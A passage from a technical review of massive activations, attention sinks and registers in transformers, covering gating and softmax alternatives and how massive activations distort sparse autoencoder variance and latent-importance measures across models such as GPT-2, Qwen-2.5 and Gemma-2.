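| ImageNet (1,000 classes of object) | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft models | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car models | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| Bird species | 91.3% | 18.6% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of object) | 99.4% | 97.1% | 99.3% |

A patch of empty sky can't show what model an aircraft is, so attention must have brought that information to the token from elsewhere. The token's advantage over ordinary patches is over 60 points for aircraft, cars and birds but only about 3 for ImageNet.

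Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. They trained models with extra learned tokens, called registers, to serve this purpose instead. Registers carry no part of the image, and the model discards them at the end. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. In DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and the score for locating objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. In OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, ImageNet accuracy was almost unchanged and the object-location score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. A single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from DINOv2's attention maps.

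### Do registers store information about the image?

Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret the same tokens as biases. They found up to three massive activations per image in the CLIP and DINOv2 models they examined, in fixed dimensions but on patches that varied between images. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy considerably, while setting them to their means had almost no effect on performance, as in LLaMA2-7B. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations appeared only in the third of its four registers, which also received most of the class token's attention in the last layer.

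They then tested the memory interpretation directly by replacing all the registers, at the output of every layer, with their averages over 10,000 ImageNet training images. This prevented the registers from carrying any information specific to the input image.

| DINOv2 model with four registers | ImageNet accuracy, intact | ImageNet accuracy, registers fixed at their means |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.9% | 81.7% |
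| ViT-B | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| ViT-L | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| ViT-G (largest) | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The probes show that high-norm tokens contain information about the image, and the mean ablation shows that the model can classify ImageNet images without the image-specific content of its registers. These results are compatible because a register attends to the whole image and may accumulate information that later computation doesn't require. Normalization also shrinks this information before it reaches the next block, by about tenfold if a few massive values make the register's norm ten times the usual one. A probe can compensate by learning larger weights, but the next block's weights are fixed.

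That shrinkage is much smaller than for a spike token in LLaMA2-7B, so later layers of a vision transformer could still use some of a register's content.

The mean ablation doesn't rule this out. The class token also holds information about the whole image, so the registers' copy might be useful but redundant. The ablation also covers only ImageNet classification, and it might do more harm in tasks that depend on the layout of a scene. A more sensitive test would replace each image's registers with those from a different image. This would supply false information instead of just removing information, so if the model uses the registers, its answers should shift towards the other image's class.

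### Moving the outliers without retraining

Darcet's team probed patches in a model without registers, so the probes and the mean ablation mostly concerned different models. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) closed part of this gap in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by probing the registers themselves. They also found a way to add registers to an already trained model.

In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the high-norm patches appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that block were consistently very active on all of these patches. Jiang's team call them register neurons. To move the outliers, they copy each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both move to the chosen token. The procedure did not work on random neurons, even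 when they were given the register neurons' activations, so the effect depends on the directions that the register neurons write.

This method can arrange high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. It can also move the outliers to an added token, called a test-time register, that starts as a vector of zeros. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for probes on different tokens in DINOv2 ViT-L.

| Token | Probe accuracy |
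|---|---|
| Class token | 85.6% |
| Central patch | 73.3% |
| High-norm patch | 84.5% |
| Trained register | 83.1% |
| Test-time register | 84.5% |

A probe on the trained registers of DINOv2 ViT-L classifies 83.1% of images correctly, yet replacing all the registers with constants lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. This is the clearest case in which a probe detects information that a task does not require.

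The test-time register reaches 84.5% although it starts with no content and the model was not trained with such a token. Global information in a token therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training prepared that particular token as memory. But the register neurons put the new token into the same state as a high-norm patch, and training may have led the attention heads to send global information to any token in that state.

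Jiang and colleagues also found that a constant key and value in each attention head can replace whatever the outlier tokens contribute to ImageNet classification in OpenCLIP. Setting the register neurons to zero, so that no token becomes an outlier, lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then recorded the key and value of a test-time register in every head, averaged both over 1,000 images, and gave each head its averages as an extra key and value. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no token in any layer had an unusually long vector.

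Becoming an outlier also erases the information a token held before. Writing a misleading word on an object can make CLIP name the word instead of the object, a known weakness. In about 1,000 such images, this attack worked 50.5% of the time. When Jiang's team moved the outliers onto the patches that contained the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing with a plain colour (7.6%). This fits the poor results of Darcet's probes for position and pixels.

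One test-time register seems to contribute nearly the same thing to other tokens as five do, with a cosine similarity of 0.985 between the two contributions in the last attention layer. A single token built from the largest value in each dimension of four trained registers matched their contribution less closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.834. Trained registers may therefore do something beyond holding large values.

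### Registers that divide the work

In some newer models, different registers have different roles. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) probed the registers of an image-generation model. Probe accuracy was about 90% for some registers, 40% for others and 2% for a third group. The registers with the highest norms had the lowest accuracy and acted as sinks, while those with moderate norms held varied information about the image. In one example, some of the moderate-norm registers attended to the background and others to a bird, its beak or the branch it sat on.

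This differs from DINOv2, where high-norm tokens are among the best inputs for a probe. So one cannot tell from a token's high norm whether it holds information about the image. The finding about the moderate-norm registers also comes from probing, and testing whether image generation depends on what they hold would require a mean ablation in the same model.

*VGGT-Ω* (2026) designs registers to carry information. The model processes several images at once, and each image has its own registers, which collect global information and exchange it with the registers of other images. The paper also uses the registers in further applications instead of discarding them at the end. If the exchange matters, replacing these registers with their means should noticeably hurt performance. The claim that registers are biases holds well for DINOv2 on ImageNet, but whether it is true of other models depends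 on the architecture and the task.

### An extra key and value in GPT-2

For language models, Sun, Chen and colleagues built the constant into attention from the start of training. They gave each head one additional key $k'$ and value $v'$, both learned and both the same for every text:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

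For a single query $q$ with scores $s_i$ for the tokens in view, the head's output is

$$o = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}\,v_i + e^{s'}\,v'}{\sum_i e^{s_i} + e^{s'}}, \qquad s' = \frac{q\cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The pair is constant, but its effect depends on the query. The output is close to $v'$ when the query matches $k'$ well and matches no token in the text, but the extra pair has little effect on the output when the query matches some token much better.

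Three small GPT-2 models were trained: an ordinary one, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one with extra key-value pairs in its attention. All three performed equally well. Only the first two developed massive activations. In the third, the largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer.

Comparing the sink token with the extra key-value pairs helps explain what massive activations do. A sink token gives the model a fixed place to attend to, but each layer still has to compute a key and a value from that token's current state. A huge value in the residual stream keeps the token's normalized state nearly constant, so every later layer gets a stable key and value. The extra pairs supply these directly, so the model doesn't need massive activations. Vision transformers follow the same pattern. Registers only move the large values out of the image tokens, while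 fixed keys and values in OpenCLIP made the large values unnecessary.

Adding a constant vector to each head's output did not prevent massive activations, so apparently a constant works only if it competes with the text for attention weight. These experiments used only a small GPT-2, and larger models might behave differently.

Among the ways of preventing sinks, Su and colleagues list gates, changes to the softmax and learned attention biases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company released with open weights in August 2025, change the softmax. Each head has a learned number $b$ that enters only the denominator:

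$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This is equivalent to an extra key that scores $b$ for every query and has a value of zero. If $b$ is 4 and 999 tokens score −4, as in the earlier example of a sink, the extra key receives the 75% of the weight that the sink received and adds nothing to the head's output. Although $b$ is fixed, how much it reduces the output depends on how well the text matches the query.

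A working model with this term shows that the design is viable, but measuring the term's contribution requires comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without it.

### Changing the normalization in a 7-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran such comparisons at a larger scale. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, changing one part of the design at a time, and tested the models on sentences from another dataset. The table covers changes to normalization and the feed-forward blocks.

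| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GELU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
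| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at each block's output, much as Gemma-2 does. In a vector with 4,096 dimensions, RMSNorm can produce a value of at most 64 if its learned weights are 1, so a single block cannot add a value of several thousand to one dimension unless those weights become very large. With this change, the largest activation fell by 86%, perplexity improved slightly, and the sink ratio barely changed.

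DynamicTanh applies a bounded, S-shaped function to each value separately, so unlike with RMSNorm, a huge value doesn't affect the others in the same vector. Growing one therefore wouldn't help the model create a constant. With DynamicTanh, the massive activations mostly disappeared but the model still used its first token as a sink, so a sink doesn't require a massive activation. The sink ratio was the highest of the three normalization variants.

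The variant with the smallest activations, 92 at most, normalizes a block's input only for the queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations mainly serve to influence queries and keys. A simpler explanation may be that this variant computes the values from the unnormalized state. A massive activation would then pass into a head's output at full size, so training would tend to suppress it.

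The feed-forward block rows show that SwiGLU is not necessary. A model made entirely of attention blocks still reached 637, though the value built up over several layers.

Training settings also changed the size of massive activations without a matching change in sinks or perplexity. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell to 33.8% and perplexity worsened to 10.4. Training on twice as much text halved the largest activation to 1,848, but the sink ratio rose to 63.3% and perplexity improved to 9.5. This mismatch is expected because normalization largely cancels such differences in size.

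The tables give one value per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so a gap of 0.1 in perplexity may be due to chance. A largest activation of 520 or 153 may still count as massive, depending on the median, which the tables do not include.

### Gates that can close a head

A gate lets a model turn down an attention head without a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 versions, mostly in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. Their gate multiplies the output $Y$ of attention by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's normalized state $X$:

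$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. If the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing for this token, regardless of which tokens it attends to. The table shows the main versions after training on 400 billion tokens. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

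| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One per dimension of each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the output, but the same for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On each token's value vector | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| One per dimension, but never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

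The gate in the last row has the same structure and input as the best one, but it can't reduce a head's output by more than half. With this gate, the first token still received 45.1% of the attention, compared with 46.7% without a gate. A gate therefore has to be able to close to replace the sink. In the best version, the average gate value was only 0.116, so most gates were nearly closed most of the time.

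The other rows fit this explanation. If all heads share the same gates, one head can't be shut off while another stays on. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that a head attends to, not on the attending token, which determines whether the head is useful. With that gate, massive activations almost vanished, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu's team say this version did not reduce attention to the first token, but by their figures it fell by more than a third.

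Removing the sinks accounts for only part of the improvement in perplexity. The gate that cannot close still lowered perplexity by 0.126, almost half of the full 0.265 reduction. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity. Without a gate, the matrix that computes the values and the one that processes the head's output act as a single, restricted linear map, and a gate between them lets the model compute more. Additional parameters alone do not explain the gain. One gate per head adds 1.6 million parameters and lowers perplexity to 5.792, while adding 400 million parameters as extra experts lowers it only to 5.964.

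Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the comparison in their 7-billion-parameter design and varied what the gate could depend on.

| Gate depends on | Number of gates | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No gate) | | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state | One per dimension | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
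| Current hidden state | One for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per dimension | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position in the text | Not stated | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's starting vector | Not stated | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

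A gate that uses only the token's position hardly reduces the sinks. One that uses the token's identity, but not its context, reduces them by about a third. Only a gate that uses the current hidden state, which includes information from earlier text, nearly eliminates them. Whether a head should be inactive therefore depends mostly on context. This is consistent with the behavior of a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on code and inactive on encyclopedia articles.

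Perplexity hardly improved, unlike in Qiu's models. But the gates had the same effect on sinks and massive activations in both a mixture-of-experts design and a dense one, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one training run.

### What every successful substitute can do

The substitutes that work all let a head reduce its contribution by an amount that depends on the attending token. A gate computed from the hidden state does this directly, while an extra key takes attention weight away from the text. The clipped softmax that Bondarenko and colleagues tried on BERT can set all of a head's weights to zero. Designs that could not reduce a head's contribution in this way largely failed. Massive activations or sinks remained with a constant vector in the output, a fixed gate, a gate based on position, or a gate that could not close.

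This is stronger evidence that sinks let heads do nothing than ablating a sink could provide, because zeroing a sink also disturbs every later layer, whereas these models learned all their weights with the substitute in place. It also clarifies why the model needs a constant key and value, which are useful because heads can vary how much they attend to them. A transformer with ordinary softmax attention may well need some such fixed point, but this can be a learned parameter outside the text, so the first word does not have to carry a value of several thousand in two of its dimensions.

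None of these experiments proves that the function is necessary, because each replaces it rather than removing it. A few models have little of either the original or a substitute. Small DINOv2 models have no high-norm patches. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no massive activations in MAE ViT-L, a vision model trained to reconstruct missing parts of images, although one of its dimensions is large for every token and may serve as a constant of another kind.

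In language models, narrow attention heads come closest to such a test. Sun, Canziani and colleagues divided the same total head dimension into different numbers of heads. Going from 32 heads of 128 dimensions to 512 heads of 8 lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 11.0% and raised perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. The narrow heads may do worse because they can't form sinks, or because 8 dimensions are too few to match queries with keys in general. Adding gates to both models could separate these explanations. If the lack of sinks is the problem, gates should help the model with narrow heads much more than the one with wide heads.

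The comparisons among language models also rest mostly on perplexity and standard tests. Models with the same perplexity can differ in other ways, and those trained by Qiu and colleagues differ in how well they handle longer texts. The team prepared one model with gates and one without for texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.77 on RULER, a test of long-text skills, and the ordinary model scored 79.50. The team then stretched both models' position signals to cover 128,000 tokens, without further training. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model's score fell to 72.88 and the ordinary model's to 37.94. Qiu's team suggest that the ordinary model relies on sinks to regulate its attention, and that this pattern can't adapt when the position signals change. They did not test this explanation by intervening on the sinks. If it is correct, this is another case of a trained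 model depending on a solution it could have done without.

A trained model still depends on these parts even though transformers trained differently can work well without them. OpenCLIP loses 15.7 points of ImageNet accuracy when its register neurons are set to zero, and LLaMA2-7B collapses without its four massive activations. Removing such a part from a finished model requires either supplying the constant that the later layers learned to rely on, as Jiang and colleagues did with their averaged keys and values, or training the model further until it no longer needs the part.

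## How massive activations distort sparse autoencoders

Later layers of a trained model rely on its massive activations, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that stands in for the residual stream has to reproduce them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this distorts two common measures of SAEs. One is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs. The other is the importance of a latent, which researchers measure by how much worse the model predicts without it. In several models, most of the latents that look most important do not reappear when researchers retrain the SAE.

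### Why most of the variance lies along one direction

An SAE learns from the states of many tokens at once. A massive activation hardly varies from one spike token to the next, but ordinary tokens don't have it, so it varies enormously over the whole collection. Suppose that 1.4% of tokens have a component of 3,000 along one direction and the others have none. The variance along that direction is

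$$0.014 \times 0.986 \times 3000^2 \approx 124{,}000$$

If the tokens otherwise lie at a typical distance of 65 from their average, all remaining directions together add only about 4,200 to the variance. A single direction then holds 97% of the variance. This is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. In GPT-2, where 1.4% of tokens had unusually long vectors, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 96.9% of the variance. Across the ten models they tested, its share in a middle layer ranged from about 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

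One direction is enough because the ratios between the massive activations are nearly the same from token to token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also reports that their direction stays stable in the layers after they appear. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share rises from 21% to 93% over two layers, stays near that level through the middle of the network, and is 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, the share is about 5% or less at every layer.

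Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, derived a similar result for single texts. They write the states of a text's tokens as the rows $x_0, x_1, \dots$ of a matrix. The square of its largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the most squared length that any one direction can account for. The first token's own direction is one candidate, so

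$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \lVert x_0\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\ne 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. If the first token has a length of 3,000 and 99 others have a length of 100, the first term is 9,000,000 and the others have a total squared length of 990,000. One direction then accounts for at least 90% of the total, even if every other token is perpendicular to it. (This calculation does not subtract the mean, whereas PC1 does.)

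Researchers had already noticed that a model's states look compressed into few directions in the middle layers, a pattern they call a compression valley. In six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the valley begin where the first token's vector grew and attention heads started to use that token as a sink. When they removed the first feed-forward block's output at the first token in Llama-3-8B, the sinks disappeared. The entropy of the singular values, which is low when few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

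The inequality holds even if the other tokens keep all their information about the text, although "compression" suggests that the model discards some. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, PC1's share fell from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2 and from 96.6% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the first token of each text causes nearly all of the apparent compression in these two models. The share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 91.6% in Pythia-1.4B, presumably because later tokens have massive activations too.

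PC1's share also depends on text length, since longer texts usually have a smaller proportion of spike tokens. In Pythia-160M it was 87.6% for texts of 128 tokens, 66.6% for 512 and 33.0% for 2,049. Most of Delisle and Tan's experiments use texts of at most 128 tokens, where the problem is severe.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Most of their experiments use TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest latents for each token, here 64, and set the rest to zero. TopK SAEs do not penalize the size of an activation, unlike SAEs that penalize every active latent.

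Suppose a spike token has a component of 1,000 along PC1, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1 in that direction. One latent that points along $v$ can reproduce the component with an activation of 1,000. Two latents that point mostly elsewhere can do so equally well. Let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to $v$, and let the latents write the directions $0.2v + 0.98u$ and $0.2v - 0.98u$. If both have an activation of 2,500, the result is

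$$(500v + 2450u) + (500v - 2450u) = 1000v$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, and the reconstruction is perfect. Both solutions fit within the budget of 64 latents, so the training objective does not favour either. Another training run could use a different perpendicular direction in place of $u$, and its latents would then have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with these two. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct such a signal perfectly.

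The proof shows only that these solutions exist. The evidence that training finds them comes from the trained SAEs. For each latent, the two researchers computed its alignment, the squared cosine between its direction and PC1. Latents with low alignment recurred in other runs at the normal rate. Those with intermediate alignment, which the researchers call tiles, recurred at most 2.6% of the time. The intermediate range starts at 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use.

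On spike tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had an alignment of at least 0.01. Nearly all the active latents are therefore used to reconstruct a single number. In GPT-2, lowering $k$ to 32 reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to 35, while doubling the dictionary size barely changed it, to 64.

Five of the ten SAEs also had one or two latents that aligned closely with PC1 and recurred in every run. Gemma-2-2B had two, which would fit the opposing pair of dense latents that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found along PC1 in Gemma Scope.

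### The most important latents are the least reproducible

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of latents had a counterpart in a second run. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% had a counterpart, and across nine runs about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of the unmatched latents still had accurate descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

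Delisle and Tan tested the expectation that the latents that matter most to the model recur most reliably across runs. They set one latent at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, measured how much the model's loss rose, and ranked the latents by this increase. They counted a latent as shared if another run had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Latents shared, whole dictionary | Latents shared, top 50 |
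|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In the five most affected models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. This happens because the tiles fill the top of the ranking in these models.

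The expected pattern returns further down the ranking. In GPT-2, the sharing rate is 45.8% for the top 150 latents and 60.1% for the top 300. Over the whole dictionary, more important latents are slightly more reproducible in every model, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. But researchers often pick latents from the top of such a ranking, for instance to trace which latents a model uses for a task.

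The result seems to contradict Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared latents that recurred in at least 95% of the other runs with those that recurred in at most 5%. Removing the unstable latents did much less damage, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. However, they drew latents at random from each group, and tiles are rare, so most of the unstable latents they removed would have been ordinary ones. A large enough draw would still include some tiles, so it would be worth checking how many tiles these SAEs contain.

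Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs span similar regions of the residual stream, though their individual directions differ. Tiles are a clear example, because each run's tiles can combine to give PC1. Instability across the rest of the dictionary must have other causes, because removing PC1 from the SAE's input leaves the overall sharing rate between 44% and 68%.

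### What removing a tile measures

Removing the first of the two tiles in the example above changes the reconstruction from $1000v$ to $500v - 2450u$. The reconstruction loses half of its PC1 component and gains a large component along $u$ that was not in the original state, because the first tile no longer cancels the second tile's $u$ component. This new component accounts for 96% of the squared error.

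Delisle and Tan tested this by splitting each latent's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. They then removed the whole contribution or just one part. The table shows the sum of the increases in loss from removing each of the top 50 latents separately.

| Model | Whole latent removed | Only the part along PC1 removed | Only the perpendicular part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
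| GPT-2 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 4.71 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.38 | −0.03 | 3.39 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.68 | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |

In these four models, removing only the perpendicular part reproduces 88–100% of the damage while leaving the reconstruction of PC1 unchanged. Across nine models, the range is 71–107%.

This doesn't yet prove that broken cancellation is the cause, because an ordinary latent with no PC1 component would also give a figure near 100%. The Gemma models, whose top latents are mostly ordinary, give about 106%. Comparing the perpendicular parts with their vector sum provides better evidence. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the squared lengths of the perpendicular parts of the PC1-aligned latents add up to 457 times the squared length of their vector sum, so they cancel almost completely. For random sets of latents, the ratio is about 1.

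Removing the top 50 latents of Qwen-2.5-7B together also gives a different result from removing them one at a time. Removing their parts perpendicular to PC1 together raises the loss by 1.98, while the increases from separate removals add up to 5.07. For their parts along PC1, the joint increase is 4.43 and the separate increases add up to 0.28. Losses need not add up exactly, but this is a large reversal in which part matters more. Together, these latents supply a component that the model depends on. The importance score of a single latent mostly reflects the unbalanced state that its removal leaves behind, not the latent's own role, so the damage is largely what Li and Janson call spoofing.

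If so, a more natural replacement value should help, and in some models it does. When Delisle and Tan replaced each non-zero activation with another non-zero value of the same latent, the sharing rate among GPT-2's top 50 was 83.0%, compared with 5.5% for zero ablation. In Pythia-1.4B, it was only 27.5%. Mean ablation did not help GPT-2 (4.0%), probably because a tile is inactive on most tokens, so its mean is close to zero.

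### PC1 is critical but holds little about the text

Delisle and Tan also replaced the PC1 component with its average over all tokens in the models without an SAE. This replacement, which is close to zero ablation, raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Using the average at each position instead did almost no harm in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, where the spike is mainly on the first token. This matches the earlier result for LLaMA2-7B. But the loss rose to 4.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.97 to 3.27 in Pythia-6.9B. When spikes also occur later, at positions that depend on the text, the average at a position mixes spike tokens with ordinary ones. The loss may rise because averaging removes the information about where the spikes were, or because the averaged value is one that does not normally occur in the model. Keeping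 the spikes on their own tokens and fixing only their size would separate these explanations.

PC1 holds little information useful for classifying text. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on four tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Average accuracy was 79–86% with the full activation and 38–40% with PC1 alone, compared with roughly 35% for guessing. Removing PC1 from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. PC1 does carry some information about the token, since in Pythia-1.4B its size had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with how common the token is.

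### Explaining 99.96% of the variance and missing a third of the rest

The usual score for an SAE's reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), its squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Let $E_1$ be the squared error along PC1 and $E_c$ the error in all other directions. Let $V$ be the total variance and $w$ PC1's share of it, which leaves a content variance of $(1-w)V$. Because PC1 is perpendicular to the other directions, the errors simply add:

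$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_1 + E_c}{V}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{E_c}{(1-w)V}$$

The SAEs reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, and $E_1$ is less than 0.3% of the total error. If one drops it, the total FVU becomes $E_c/V$, and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

For GPT-2, $w$ is 0.9685, so the content error is $1/(1 - 0.9685) \approx 31.7$ times the error implied by the total score. Delisle and Tan measured the same ratio.

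| Model | Variance explained | Content variance missed | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 99.56% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.17% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE ranks best of the six by the usual score but worst by content variance. The Gemma SAEs rank worst by the usual score. PC1 alone accounts for 99.89% of Qwen's variance, so a method that reproduced only each token's PC1 coordinate would do almost as well as the full SAE on the usual score.

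The 33% figure somewhat overstates the error on ordinary tokens, where the SAE still misses about 28%. The 1.9% of Qwen's tokens with very long vectors account for roughly a quarter of the total content error, because their errors are about 18 times as large as those on other tokens. Much of the error on these tokens is probably left over from tiles that don't cancel perfectly, and RMSNorm shrinks it before it reaches the next block.

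### Three ways to correct the measures

A penalty on activation size favors aligned latents during training because they need less total activation. In the example, one aligned latent needs 1,000, while the two tiles need 5,000. In GPT-2, a penalty of 0.3 times the sum of the activations raised the sharing rate of the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active latents and the content error changed by less than 1%. SAEs that use such a penalty instead of TopK had sharing rates of 95–100% in every model, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that this older design is more stable.

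Training with the penalty raised the number of latents with an intermediate alignment from 65 to about 1,300, rather than replacing the tiles with one aligned latent as the example suggests. Most of these latents now recurred in other runs. The right penalty strength may also depend on the training settings, since the same penalty left almost no latents active in a separate set of GPT-2 runs.

Delisle and Tan's main proposal, PC1 bypass, subtracts each activation's PC1 component, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back to the SAE's output. The SAE then doesn't have to reconstruct PC1, and the language model still receives the signal that its attention sinks need.

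For an existing SAE, one can instead exclude from the ranking all latents with an alignment of at least 0.01. This post-hoc exclusion needs no retraining and removes at most 4% of the latents in use. The table compares both methods, and its last column shows how much bypass reduces the extra loss from running the model on the SAE's reconstruction.

| Model | Top 50 shared, original | Top 50 shared, post-hoc exclusion | Top 50 shared, PC1 bypass | Fall in content error with bypass | Fall in extra loss with bypass |
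|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Both methods correct the ranking about equally well, so the main reason to retrain is better reconstruction. The improvement is large only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where two thirds of the reduction in content error comes from the few tokens with very long vectors. On the other tokens, the error falls by about 15%.

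In GPT-2, an even simpler change raised the sharing rate from 5.5% to 70.0% with the same SAE: leaving the first position out of the loss used for the ranking. Much of the damage that put the tiles at the top of the ranking therefore seems to fall on one prediction per text.

#### Descriptions, classifiers and steering

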